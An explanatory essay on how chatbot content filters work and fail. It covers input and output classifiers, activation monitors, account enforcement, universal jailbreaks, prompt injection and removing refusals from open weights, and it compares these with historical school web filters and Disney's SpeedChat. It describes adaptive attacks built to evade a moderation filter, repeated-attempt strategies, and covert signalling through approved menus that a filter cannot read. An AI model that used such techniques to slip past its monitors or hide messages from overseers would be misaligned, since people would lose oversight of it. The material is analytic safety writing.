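# Getting around content filters in consumer chatbots, and why filters are hard to make unexploitable

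## What a chatbot's content filter is and how it can fail

A content filter is any mechanism that stops a system from receiving or producing a forbidden kind of content. Schools put them on their web connections in the 1990s, and email providers use them to block spam. Consumer chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude have two kinds of content filter. One is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline certain requests. The other is a classifier, a smaller automated system that checks the model's inputs or outputs and can block them.

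Companies use these filters to withhold help with, for example, weapons, computer break-ins and self-harm. Users keep finding ways past them, and the companies respond with patches, which block techniques once they become known. Much the same happened earlier with web filters, children's chat and spam. The companies concede that their filters let some prohibited content through. How much this matters depends on where in the system a filter fails and what its makers wanted it to do.

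### One request, several checks

A graduate student might ask a chatbot why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing, but so might someone trying to make a weapon. For that reason, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, lists such troubleshooting among the "dual-use" help that the company restricts for ordinary users.

The system first runs an input check on the request. The simplest kind is a second call to a language model, whose answer the system compares with a set of rules. The British government's chatbot works this way, and its input check may look for attempts to trick the system or expose its hidden instructions, according to the technical documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*. OpenAI's monitoring has two stages. A fast classifier checks only whether the conversation touches on biology, chemistry or computer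 security. If it does, a slower model trained to reason about safety identifies which category of threat, if any, the response falls into, and blocks high-risk responses. The two stages probably exist largely for speed. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared six filters and found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 took roughly 250 times as long per sample as LlamaGuard, a small classifier from Meta.

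An input check of any design can use only the user's words. It runs before the chatbot answers, and the virus question reads the same no matter who typed it.

The next safeguard is the model itself, with its refusal training. It can take the whole conversation into account and, instead of blocking a request outright, explain the general principle while leaving out the operational detail. Its weakness is that nearly all its information about the user comes from the user, so it generally can't verify a claimed profession or purpose. Resistance to deliberate attack varies greatly between models. On a set of adversarial prompts about high-risk biology, with all other safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and its successor GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI built that set from prompts designed to defeat earlier models, so Sol's score is little guide to how it handles ordinary traffic,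 and Astra's measures its performance only against a fixed list of attacks.

While the model writes, another classifier may monitor its activations, the internal numbers it uses to compute each word. If these suggest that harmful content is coming, OpenAI's system pauses the text, runs a separate check, and then blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI reserves this system for higher-risk uses.

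The output check examines the answer itself, so it can catch a dangerous reply to an innocent-looking question. But it tends to lack context. In the earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers, the output classifier judged each reply in isolation, according to a United Nations University summary of the research. Even a check with access to the full conversation can miss a harmful plan, because each reply may be a harmless step in it. OpenAI's threat model includes users who spread permissible steps over several sessions, accounts and products and put the pieces together themselves.

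Account enforcement is meant to deal with some of this. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag ChatGPT conversations or accounts, and trained staff then read the flagged material alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and users can appeal. OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary that it can switch on, short of a ban, for accounts it considers risky, so two people who type the same virus question may get different answers. But OpenAI warns developers who build on its models that blocking a user works only if they can stop that user from opening a new account, and its system card calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool".

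The last layer is log review. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together to find things like automated influence campaigns, in which no single message has to break a rule. The company's staff also monitor social media and hacker forums for new techniques. Log review covers more than any other layer, but it also acts latest, usually after the user has received the answer.

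Defence in depth means stacking several imperfect safeguards so that an attacker must get past all of them. Two checks that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a hundred if they failed independently, but still one in ten if they had the same weakness. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from the classifiers, hoping to make their failures less correlated.

A filter adds a second layer of protection, but early evidence suggests that attacks designed to get past it usually succeed. Xin and colleagues ran ten published attacks, most of them developed against models with no filter, and found that nearly every one could be detected by at least one filter. They then took an automated attack that rewrites its prompt until the model complies, and changed it to count an attempt as successful only if the reply also got past OpenAI's moderation filter. This raised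 its success rate against the filtered system from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% when there was no filter. The adapted attack did need more rounds, 3.42 on average instead of 2.03. The test was preliminary and used one small open model, so the percentages shouldn't be assumed to apply to ChatGPT or Claude.

### Jailbreaks, and two things that resemble them

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a chatbot to produce what its safeguards should have stopped. To succeed against a layered system, the prompt must pass the input check, and the reply must pass the output check and still contain the forbidden help. Xin and colleagues found a trade-off in some of the more advanced attacks, which escaped detection but worked less well.

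A universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that works on most forbidden requests in a domain, such as biology or computer security. Testers set different thresholds. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), counts a technique as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The contest reported in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) required detailed answers to all ten of its forbidden questions. A report that testers "found no universal jailbreak" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition they used.

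The distinction matters because a single answer is rarely enough to build a weapon. OpenAI expects that an attacker in biology would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so it worries less about one response that gets past one layer than about a technique that keeps working. This reasoning does not apply to every kind of content. In a conversation with a suicidal teenager, one bad reply may be enough to cause the harm.

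Prompt injection is a different attack, although the two often appear together in the same safety documents. Here the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads on someone else's behalf. A user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, say, and text on the page tells the assistant to send the user's files elsewhere. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker. In this kind of injection the user is usually the victim, and the remedy is to teach the model whose instructions count, which has little to do with forbidden subjects. (OpenAI also uses the term "direct" prompt injection for a user's own attempt to override higher-priority instructions, and that comes closer to jailbreaking.)

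People can also remove safeguards by altering the model itself. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and some developers publish them for anyone to download. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer faces no input check, output check, account or log, and can remove the refusals with a modest amount of further training. Similarly, OpenAI measures dangerous abilities using "helpful-only" versions of its models in areas where the public versions would refuse. ChatGPT and Claude run on their companies' servers, and the companies don't publish their weights, so people who want to get around their filters have to do it through the conversation.

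### Where to set the threshold

A classifier typically scores each request for how likely it is to be harmful, and the system blocks any request that scores above a threshold chosen by the company. Any threshold will produce both false positives, which are harmless requests that the filter blocks, and misses, which are forbidden requests or outputs that it lets through. Many false positives amount to over-blocking.

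Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful and 999,000 are harmless. A filter that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would block 990 harmful requests, miss 10, and block 9,990 harmless requests. Of the 10,980 requests it blocks, about 9% would be harmful.

Suppose a filter is right 99% of the time on both harmful and harmless requests, and harmless requests outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1. About ten of every eleven people it stops will have done nothing wrong, because a 1% error rate on so many harmless requests produces far more flags than the few harmful requests do. A company that banned users after a single flag would ban about ten innocent people for each guilty one, which is a good argument for having staff read the conversation first.

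Moving the threshold exchanges one error for the other. The looser and tighter settings below use invented but plausible rates.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Misses | False positives | Harmful share of what is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 90% | 0.1% | 100 | 999 | 47% |
| As in the example | 99% | 1% | 10 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Tighter | 99.9% | 5% | 1 | 49,950 | 2% |

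Going from the middle setting to the tighter one blocks nine more harmful requests and about 40,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the nine requests could lead to. In a July 2026 account of its computer-security classifiers, Anthropic calls the probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway a "safety margin", and says it can widen or narrow that margin. It blocked almost all biology questions when it launched its Claude Fable 5 model, for the same reason. OpenAI warned users in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work.

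Measured error rates show the same tension. Xin and colleagues paired each harmful request in their test with a harmless one on the same topic. LlamaGuard caught 96% of the harmful requests and flagged 6% of the harmless ones, while o3 caught 99% and flagged 14%. PromptGuard, another filter from Meta, flagged every request, harmful or harmless. False positives were typically requests for history or news that contained words like "bomb". The harmless requests were deliberately close to forbidden ones, so ordinary traffic should produce a lower rate of false positives.

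However, this trade-off holds only for a given classifier. One that better separates the two kinds of request can reduce both errors, or reduce one with little increase in the other. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, while still generally triggering on harmful and dual-use ones. By contrast, when the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on, it found about half as many misses as with Astra's predecessor but almost five times as many false positives. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2%, but allowed only 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

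### Three things a filter might be for

None of these rates alone shows whether a filter works, because people want different things from one. The strictest goal is that no one ever gets past it. The filter in the example falls short of that goal ten times per million requests, and no setting in the table would meet it. OpenAI does not claim to meet it either, and writes in its system card that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model built on deep learning, the method behind all current chatbots.

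A more modest goal is that few people get past the filter. The catch rate is a fair guide to this if most people try once and give up. It becomes a poor guide when one person finds a technique and shares it, because the next thousand users need no skill to use it.

The remaining goal is to make getting past the filter take more effort than it is worth. Catch rates can be very misleading here, because a determined attacker tries again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. OpenAI accounts for repeated attempts in one of its jailbreak tests, which a model passes only if it resists all *n* attempts. Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from each refusal, which improves their chances, but an account that keeps setting off the classifiers may be banned before the hundredth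 attempt.

A more direct measure is the cost to break, the time or money an attacker needs to find a working jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates the cost of a universal jailbreak at $58 for the weakest of four leading models and more than $14,000 for the two strongest. The higher figure would put off a bored teenager and probably most criminals, but it would be negligible for a state weapons programme, so a filter can deter some attackers but not others.

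All three goals apply to each of the eight cases below, from school web filters to a mathematical argument about filters weaker than the models they guard.

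## Web filters in schools, libraries and homes, 1996 to 2007

Web filters were the first content filters many families encountered. Parents, schools and libraries installed competing products such as Net Nanny, CyberPatrol and SurfWatch, mainly to keep children away from pornography. The person being filtered was usually a child with plenty of spare time, who sometimes understood the computer better than the adult in charge of it.

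### Lists of addresses and lists of words

Most of these products worked from a block list, a list of web addresses that the vendor considered unsuitable, and refused any request for a page on it. The lists ran from several hundred thousand to two million sites, according to *Technology-Based Tools for Users*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 2002 report on young people and internet pornography. Many filters also had a list of forbidden words, typically hundreds, which they checked against the user's search or the text of a page before displaying it. Vendors usually kept these word lists secret. A few products analysed phrases or images instead, but vendors didn't market them widely.

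Block lists missed new pages until the vendor found them, and word lists missed new slang. Filters also blocked harmless pages, often for silly reasons. Beaver College in Pennsylvania complained that filters in school libraries were hiding its website from applicants, and it changed its name to Arcadia. One filter blocked the biographies of members of a federal commission on protecting children online if they had graduated *magna cum laude*. Some filters blocked numerical addresses, which unrelated sites can share, so blocking one site could also block a harmless one. Vendors also had more reason to block a doubtful page than to let it through.

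The report separated mistakes of this kind from overly broad policies, though people who complain about over-blocking often mean both. Software that blocks pages about beaver dams has made an error that any human reviewer would correct. But if a school has decided to block everything about drugs and a student can't read about marijuana, the software is working as intended, and a more accurate filter would block the same page.

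### Ways round

A block list applies to addresses, but the same page can be reached through more than one address. A proxy is a site that fetches other pages for a visitor, so a filter that checks only addresses checks the proxy's address and lets the page through. A mirror is a copy of a blocked site at a new address, and it stays available until the filter's vendor discovers it. Vendors responded by adding sites that helped people evade filters to their block lists. Because translation services and web archives also fetch pages on request and could be misused in the same way, a number of filters blocked them too, including for pupils who only wanted a translation.

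Anyone with the right privileges could switch off filtering software on a home computer. The National Academies committee noted that teenagers often had those privileges because they looked after the family computer. A filter on a school's own server was harder to defeat because pupils couldn't get at the machine.

Filters that examined each page as it arrived would have closed many of these gaps, because the content is the same whatever address it comes from, but they were harder to build and much less common. No filter in a school could block pages on a computer at a friend's house.

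Many users didn't need to evade the filter. The committee pointed out that someone looking for explicit pictures in general would accept them from any of thousands of pages, and no vendor was likely to have listed every page.

### Peacefire and the Children's Internet Protection Act

In August 1996 Bennett Haselton founded Peacefire, a website that campaigned for the free-speech rights of internet users, especially those under 18. Its motto was "You'll understand when you're younger." Peacefire published the filters' errors, along with information and tools for getting past them.

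One of Peacefire's tests was to build web pages from politically sensitive remarks by conservative politicians and submit the pages to a filter company. If the company blocked them, Peacefire revealed the source and asked why the same words were acceptable on a better-known site. Peacefire also presented evidence that several products blocked sites no employee had looked at, although the products' makers claimed otherwise. SurfWatch blocked gay and lesbian websites and later unblocked them. Filter companies often blocked Peacefire's own site.

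Critics of web filters and people trying to get around them both needed to know what a filter would and wouldn't block. Because the lists of blocked sites were secret, they could find out only by testing the filter. Peacefire would therefore have found it difficult to criticize filters without learning most of what it needed to get around them.

Congress tried to restrict what websites could offer children, but the courts struck down the Communications Decency Act of 1996 and later the Child Online Protection Act of 1998. The Children's Internet Protection Act, which President Clinton signed in December 2000, instead regulated schools and libraries. Those that wanted federal discounts on internet access had to install a "technology protection measure" against obscene images and images harmful to minors. Libraries could turn the filter off for an adult who asked. The American Library Association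 sued on free-speech grounds, but the Supreme Court upheld the law in 2003. About a third of public libraries gave up the money rather than install filters.

The law required a filter but didn't specify how it should work. Judging by what the committee heard on its visits, this suited the schools. In virtually every school, staff said the main reason for having a filter was to avoid controversy or legal liability. Most teachers and librarians thought filters did little to protect children, most of whom had unfiltered access elsewhere. One library system had filters on only 10 to 20% of its terminals and made no special effort to send children to them. But it could tell the community that it provided filtered access, and this seemed to satisfy people. The committee acknowledged that staff might have thought the protective benefit too obvious to mention. Teachers also liked filters because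 they kept pupils on task and prevented some embarrassing confrontations.

So a filter can also show parents and officials that an institution has done something, a purpose beyond the three set out earlier (stopping everyone, stopping most people, or making evasion take more effort). A filter that half the pupils can get past may still serve this purpose, which explains why evidence of evasion did so little to reduce the number of filters.

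### How much the filters blocked

The best measurements of the period came from a lawsuit over the Child Online Protection Act, which required commercial pornography sites to check visitors' ages, for example by asking for a credit card number. To defend the law against a free-speech challenge, the Justice Department had to show that no less restrictive measure would protect children as effectively, and filters were the obvious alternative. The government, which required filters in schools, therefore had an interest in showing how much they missed. It commissioned a study from Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley.

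Stark's *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering* describes the study's design. He obtained random samples of 50,000 pages from Google's search index and a million from MSN's. A team at the consultancy CRA International then tried to view about 11,000 of the Google pages and 40,000 of the MSN pages, and sorted the working pages by hand. In each index, about 1.1% of the pages were adult entertainment. The team ran the filters on these explicit pages and on random samples of the clean pages, which had no nudity or reference to sex. The table gives the range of results across the two indexes for six of the fifteen filter settings.

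| Filter and setting | Explicit pages missed | Clean pages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| AOL, Mature Teen | 8.6–8.9% | 22.6–23.6% |
| CyberSitter, default | 12.7–16.5% | 3.6–4.1% |
| SafeEyes | 15.2–16.2% | 3.2–3.3% |
| MSN, Pornography | 16.8–18.7% | 10.3–19.6% |
| Net Nanny, Level 2 | 44.0–46.1% | 2.2–3.3% |
| Norton, default | 54.9–60.2% | 0.7–1.4% |

AOL's and Norton's filters were at opposite ends of the usual trade-off between misses and false positives. But SafeEyes did better than MSN's pornography setting on both, so not all the differences between products came from that trade-off.

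Because explicit pages were so rare, most of the filters again blocked more clean pages than explicit ones. Stark calculated that, in the indexes, AOL's filter would block 22 or 23 clean pages for every explicit one, and SafeEyes about three and a half. The ratio depends heavily on what people look at. Among the results of the most popular searches, where 14% of pages were explicit, AOL's filter blocked more than 98% of the explicit pages and only about 1.1 clean pages for each.

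Although the Justice Department had a stake in the outcome, the study was much better designed than the tests cited by the other side's expert. One had relied on a single Google search for pornography, and another had used at most 30 pages. The main limitation of Stark's study was that it had few explicit pages, only about 110 in the Google sample, so small differences between filters probably mean little. He also measured how filters handled pages only when nobody was trying to get past them.

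The courts struck down the law anyway, largely because it was too broad and wasn't the least restrictive way to protect children. A filter that misses one explicit page in ten can still be better than the alternatives.

In *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash of the University of Oxford examined whether children in homes with filters see less pornography. They compared what caregivers said about their use of filters with what adolescents said they had recently come across online, first in existing survey data from the European Union and then in a British study whose analysis they had specified in advance. The link between filtering and exposure was inconsistent and too small to matter in practice.

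This is consistent with Stark's figures, because a filter can block nine explicit pages in ten on the family computer while the child sees pornography on a phone or at someone else's house. The surveys could also understate the benefit of filters if parents tend to install them after a child has already looked for pornography. Still, a large protective effect from home filters should have shown up in at least one of the two studies.

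*Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of Technological Interventions to Prevent Adolescents' Exposure*, a qualitative study, cites research in Australia, Britain and the United States which found that very few parents used filters, and that a main reason was the belief that young people could easily get past them. The study also notes that most young people first see pornography by accident, before the age at which they typically look for it, and that accidental exposure may be more harmful. If so, filters would most benefit the youngest children, who are also the least likely to evade them.

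### NetAlert and Tom Wood

In August 2007 the Australian government began offering every family free filtering software, under a scheme that the press reported would cost A$84 million. Within weeks Tom Wood, a 16-year-old in Melbourne, said he had got past the filter in about 30 minutes. iTnews' *Child beats Australia's national porn filter* reported that he had left its toolbar icon in place so that the filter still appeared to be working. He also said he had got past a second product in about 40 minutes. Wood, who was something of an activist, thought adults should teach children to protect themselves online instead of installing filters for them.

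The communications minister, Helen Coonan, responded for the government on 7 September. She said checks had shown that Wood had bypassed the filter but hadn't hacked into it. He'd had administrator privileges on the computer and had used software to override the password. The government had since tested the filters again with his help. *NetAlert package effective, says Coonan* (Desmond, 2007) also reports that she admitted there was no single solution and that other children might have done the same. She defended the software as one part of a A$189 million package that included A$43.5 million for police work against online child exploitation and A$22 million for public education.

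Coonan's distinction between a bypass and a hack was technically fair, because the software that recognised pornography still worked. The bypass succeeded because the filter relied on parents controlling the computer, a weakness the National Research Council had described five years earlier. The distinction made no difference to parents, though. The icon was arguably the worst part, because it would have given Wood's parents no reason to watch him more closely, as parents can when they know a filter is off.

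Wood's half hour is a poor measure of the effort needed to break the filter, because it was one boy's time on one computer where he already had administrator privileges. The newspapers also did not count the children who had tried and failed. A reader of the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog suggested that a few hundred thousand children might have tried before one succeeded. That number was a guess, but the reasoning was sound, because the first person to announce a bypass is likely to be among the fastest. Another reader objected that the A$84 million was meant to pay for several products and for optional filtering by internet providers that had not yet started, so Wood had beaten much less than the headlines suggested.

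### One bypass for everyone

In *Australian Porn Filter Cracked*, Schneier (2007) argued that it didn't matter how clever Wood was, because any smart child could write a program that let every other child past the filter. He compared filters to the copy protection on music and films, and concluded that "technical measures just aren't going to work."

The first part of this argument is hard to dispute. Peacefire had been distributing tools for getting around filters for years. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, later described how hundreds of students in Greenwood, Indiana, reprogrammed their school-issued tablets, and it seems unlikely that each of them worked out how to do it alone.

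How well filters work once a bypass exists depends on how many children use the bypass, and which ones. Suppose that a filter blocks 91% of explicit pages, as AOL's did, and that all children come across explicit pages equally often. If a tenth of children use a program that disables the filter completely, it blocks about 82% of the explicit pages they try to open. If half of them use the program, the filter still blocks about 46%.

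But children don't all come across such pages equally often. Those who install a bypass are mostly those who want to see what the filter blocks, so the real figure would be a good deal lower among deliberate seekers. It would stay close to 91% among younger children who might land on a page by accident, because hardly any of them would install a bypass.

By Stark's figures, filters were in one way weaker against deliberate seekers than Schneier's argument implies, because seekers could get past them without a bypass program. A teenager who opened ten explicit pages chosen at random from the index would have a 61% chance of getting at least one past AOL's filter (1 − 0.91¹⁰). Norton's filter would probably let the first one through. AOL's filter did better on popular searches, missing only 1.3% of explicit results, but a teenager who tried fifty results would still have a roughly even chance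 of getting one through. A packaged bypass therefore added convenience for people whom the filter would not have stopped for long anyway.

One of Schneier's readers called the filter "a safety railing, not a prison wall", which fits the measurements better than Schneier's own conclusion. A filter is useful for keeping small children from reaching the wrong page by accident, but it doesn't help much when the person it is meant to protect is trying to get around it.

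Patching filters was also slow in 2007, because each fix had to reach every family's computer, whereas a chatbot company can update its central system for everyone at once.

### Pupils and school filters since 2024

Nearly all American schools now filter the web, and pupils routinely get round the filters. *Out of Step* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2025) reports a survey of 1,006 teachers and 1,316 high-school students, carried out in the summer of 2024 for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group in Washington. Of the teachers, 97% said their school filtered or blocked content. Of the students who knew of a filter at their school, 62% said they had used a workaround in the past school year. The survey's slides (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2025) break this down into 18% who had done so six times or more, 20% three to five times, and 24% once or twice.

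Three quarters of teachers said that their students used workarounds. This figure, which news coverage has emphasized, is weaker evidence than the students' own answers, because a teacher could truthfully say yes if only one student used them. The students' figure may be slightly low, since some may not have wanted to admit using them.

In the survey, 68% of students and 71% of teachers said that the same filters had blocked something students needed for an assignment. A 15-year-old in Northern California told The Markup, an investigative technology newsroom, about a Spanish lesson in which every link to the broadcaster Telemundo led to a picture of a padlock. She now does her homework on her own laptop, off the school's Wi-Fi, whenever she can. The Markup's *Online Censorship In Schools Is 'More Pervasive' Than Expected* (2025) also quotes Elizabeth Laird, the survey's lead author, who wondered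 whether the technology "actually does more harm than good."

She may be right, but the survey isn't enough to tell. A pupil who used a workaround twice in a year may have been blocked a hundred other times and given up, and nobody counted those times. Much of what pupils complain about is also blocked by district policy rather than by error, in the 2002 report's sense, so a more accurate filter would still block it. The Markup's *Schools were just supposed to block porn* (2024) drew on records from 16 districts in 11 states and found that schools block far more than pornography, including some sites that could support students' health and safety.

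The techniques have changed less than the tools. Lightspeed Systems' *How Students Bypass School Web Filters in 2026* lists proxies hosted on services that schools trust, fake educational sites made with AI, and paid bypass services. Lightspeed sells filters to schools, so it has a commercial interest in presenting the threat as serious. If its account is accurate, though, workarounds like those of Schneier's one smart child are now sold for a fee.

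Some websites also help pupils get around filters. In 2002 the National Academies committee reported that pornography companies had little reason to fight filters, because children can't pay. Some game sites, however, seem to be actively trying to help pupils keep playing, The Hechinger Report found, presumably because the sites earn money from advertising. The players can be very young. *Schools are trying to block children from accessing dangerous content and games* (Mader, 2026) describes a seven-year-old in California whose teacher wrote home because he was playing Minecraft and watching YouTube on his school laptop instead of working.

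New York City's schools put ChatGPT on their restricted list soon after its release in late 2022, citing worries about cheating, but had changed their minds by May 2023, according to Klein (2023). Joseph South of the International Society for Technology in Education had told Education Week (2023) that such bans wouldn't do much, since a student could use the chatbot on a personal computer and paste the answer into the school's system.

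Several school districts have tried blocking again this year. Denver Public Schools (2026) blocked ChatGPT in January over its new group chats and OpenAI's plans to allow adult content. Axios reported in March that Boulder Valley had blocked it for similar reasons (*BVSD blocks ChatGPT over new safety concerns*, 2026). In September Los Angeles blocked every generative AI tool on students' laptops and tablets, which surprised its own school board, according to Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026). These blocks are cruder than the chatbots' own filters because they withhold every answer from a pupil on a school device, including those the company would allow.

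The number of pupils who get past these blocks is uncertain. In the 2024 survey, 35% of teachers said their school blocked generative AI for schoolwork, while 36% of students had used it for school and 60% for personal purposes. Much of that use will have been at home or in schools that allowed it, and the survey didn't establish what students used workarounds for. South's objection applies regardless, because a pupil with a phone can reach a chatbot without getting past the school's filter.

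AI has also made address lists less useful, because Google now puts AI-written answers at the top of ordinary search results. The filter company Gaggle says that students use Google's AI search to read summaries of blocked sites and get instructions for workarounds, without visiting an address that a filter would stop. Gaggle made the claim without figures, in a press release for a product that addresses the problem, but the mechanism is plausible because Google's AI fetches and repackages other people's pages much as a proxy does. Fairfax County, in Virginia, wrote a browser plug-in that hides only the AI answers. *Google Says Schools Can't Have Search Without AI* (Rubin, 2026) reported in November that Google has since told schools they can keep its search engine only if they accept its AI tools, and that New York, Los Angeles and Chicago are considering other search engines.

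## Disney's attempts at safe chat for children, 1996 to 2003

When Disney began planning online worlds for children in the mid-1990s, its task seemed easier than that of school web filter makers, who had to sort pages written by strangers. Disney would design every object and menu itself, so it could leave out anything it didn't want. However, children could still combine the permitted items to express things Disney had meant to exclude.

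### HercWorld and the sentence builder

In 1996 Disney was considering a multiplayer game called HercWorld, to go with its film *Hercules*, and asked the company Electric Communities how to make such a world safe for children. Randy Farmer, a co-founder of Electric Communities whom Schneier's *Ubiquity of Communication* (2007) calls a pioneer of virtual worlds, told the story in Habitat Chronicles' *The Untold History of Toontown's SpeedChat* (2007). He was writing eleven years later, so the dialogue is probably approximate.

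When Farmer asked what standard a message had to meet, Disney said that no child would be harassed, even a child who didn't know it was happening. This ruled out relying on complaints, since a child who doesn't understand an insult won't report it. Farmer's team already thought text filters wouldn't work, and human moderators would have cost far too much, so they advised Disney to leave chat out.

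Someone at Disney suggested letting children build sentences from a small vocabulary of safe words. Disney's project manager had already seen this fail at Knowledge Adventure, a children's software company with an online world for children in hospitals. A team there had spent several weeks building menus of basic grammar and harmless nouns, such as cars and animals. The first 14-year-old boy to try the menus made a lewd remark about a giraffe and a rabbit within minutes.

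Each word the boy used was harmless on its own. The lewdness came from how he combined them and what he could expect a reader to infer, and a filter that checks words separately can't detect either.

Removing chat wouldn't have been enough to make HercWorld safe for children. Its designers wanted children to solve puzzles by pushing columns and blocks around in the world, which Disney never built. Farmer told them, "If you can put down objects, you've got chat," and pointed out that children would soon be arranging the blocks into swear words and phone numbers.

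### SpeedChat and the secret codes

The next design let users send only whole sentences written in advance. Farmer's company built a version for Zoog Disney, a block of television programmes for pre-teens, where it ran for about six months. Disney used the idea again in SpeedChat, the chat system in Toontown Online, which it launched in June 2003 as a game about cartoon characters fighting off business robots. Players picked a subject from a menu and then a sentence, and the menus changed according to what the player was doing in the game.

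Disney also wanted real-life friends to be able to type freely to each other. A player could get a secret code from the game and pass it to a friend, in the playground or by phone, and the two could chat once the friend entered it. *Building a Massively Multiplayer Game for the Million* (Mine, Shochet and Hughston, 2003), an account by three of the game's developers, stated that there was "no way to swap passwords in game". Players would therefore be able to chat only with people they already communicated with elsewhere. Each code also worked only once and expired after 48 hours if unused, and Disney capped the number of secret friends a player could have.

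Players swapped codes in the game anyway. Soon after the launch, Disney gave them houses with furniture that they could rearrange and show to visitors. A host would arrange the furniture into the shape of one character of the code, and the visitor would write it down and confirm with an approved sentence before they moved on to the next. Techdirt's *Creating Family Friendly Chat More Difficult Than Imagined* reproduces a wiki's instructions for signalling a code without furniture, using only approved sentences and the characters' movements. Other players posted their codes on message boards, which obeyed the rule about using outside channels but defeated its purpose, because any stranger could read them.

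Farmer concluded that "customers will always find a way to connect with each other." Neither he nor Disney gave figures for how many did. The wiki page suggests that the trick spread beyond a few friends, but most players may never have heard of it.

### How much a menu can carry

SpeedChat let players choose only from a finite set of sentences. Mike Goslin, who led the Toontown team, thought this proved SpeedChat was safe, and wrote in *Postmortem* (Goslin, 2004) that it was "impossible to communicate any personal information." That doesn't follow, because a finite menu limits only what a player can say in one turn, and players could take as many turns as they liked.

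The secret code in the wiki's example has six characters. If each could be any of 26 letters or ten digits, there are 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possible codes. Two players with a menu of 100 sentences can agree in advance which sequence of sentences stands for each code. Five sentences are enough, since they allow 100⁵, or ten billion, sequences. With a menu of only two sentences, they would need 32 turns, since 2³² is about 4.3 billion. Cutting the menu to a single sentence wouldn't stop them, because a player could still choose whether or not to say it.

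A player who makes *n* choices among *N* options can send any of *Nⁿ* messages, provided both players agree on what the choices mean. The options can be anything the other player can see, such as sentences, jumps or places to put a bed. The filter has no access to the agreement, which is in the players' heads or on a wiki. To close the channel completely, Disney would have had to stop players from making any choice that another player could see, which would have removed most of what made the game multiplayer.

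It could, however, make the channel slow and a stolen code less useful. The 48-hour limit and the cap on friends partly did this. Roblox, a games platform popular with children, now asks for stronger evidence that people know each other. Under the rules Roblox (2025) announced, an adult and a teenager aged 13 to 17 can chat unfiltered only if a QR code or a phone contact list confirms an existing relationship. A child could presumably still send a stranger a picture of a QR code, but this is more trouble than reading a code off a message board. The stricter rules also had false positives, and in *Expanding Trusted Friends* (2026) Roblox promised changes to make it easier for parents, children and siblings in different age groups to talk to each other.

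### What SpeedChat achieved

SpeedChat was still a considerable success. According to Goslin, the worst thing one player could say to another with it was "You stink!" A stranger in Toontown could not swear at a seven-year-old, proposition her or ask where she lived, unless she had learned a code for it. Getting around SpeedChat's limits required two willing people, one to move the furniture and the other to copy down characters, so the method was almost useless to a bully whose victim wanted nothing to do with him.

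A child who wanted to make friends had less protection. An adult posing as a child could use approved sentences to invite her to his house, then show her what to do, and she might cooperate happily. Disney's standard covered this kind of harassment, in which the child doesn't know it is happening, so SpeedChat failed by that standard. The adult gained typed chat, which Disney still filtered for profanity and logged in case of a complaint. The profanity filter could do little about someone who was being nice, though the log could help with a later investigation.

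The developers had feared that players would find the menus too restrictive, but Mine and colleagues reported that most feedback was positive. The menus also had unexpected benefits. Children who typed badly didn't have to worry about spelling, experienced players couldn't overwhelm newcomers with jargon, and shy players in test sessions became less inhibited.

Toontown ran for ten years. In *Toons Love and Letting Go*, a farewell written after it closed, Ken Goldstein, who helped launch it, remembered it as "almost perfectly safe because the community kept it that way." He gave no incident figures. If he was right, the players deserve some of the credit, and less well-behaved players might have caused more harm with the same menus.

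### Permitted lists and banned lists

Toontown also used a banned list, which is a useful comparison because the players were the same. At first they could type any name for their characters that passed a filter for offensive words. Goslin's team built up a long list of bad words and euphemisms, but players kept getting past it. Eventually Disney had a person approve every typed name, and offered a generator with several million silly names for players who didn't want to wait.

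A list of banned words, like those in web filters, misses a new spelling of a swear word until someone adds it. A list of permitted words blocks the new spelling from the start, but it also blocks every harmless word that no one has approved. Toontown later added typed chat, which didn't allow numbers at all, according to *SpeedChat Plus* on the Toontown Rewritten Wiki, which documents a fan-run successor to the game. The successor allows many numbers and much more slang, and it uses a banned list as well as a permitted one.

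Permitted lists also let unwanted messages through when users combine approved items in new ways, as the boy with the giraffe did. In 2014 the researcher Lana Yarosh described children in Petpet Park, a game with a permitted vocabulary, who combined approved words and cultural references to tell each other where they lived. A live monitor removed one such child almost at once. Yarosh was impressed, but she concluded that permitted lists work only with live monitoring, and that even a quick monitor may act too late.

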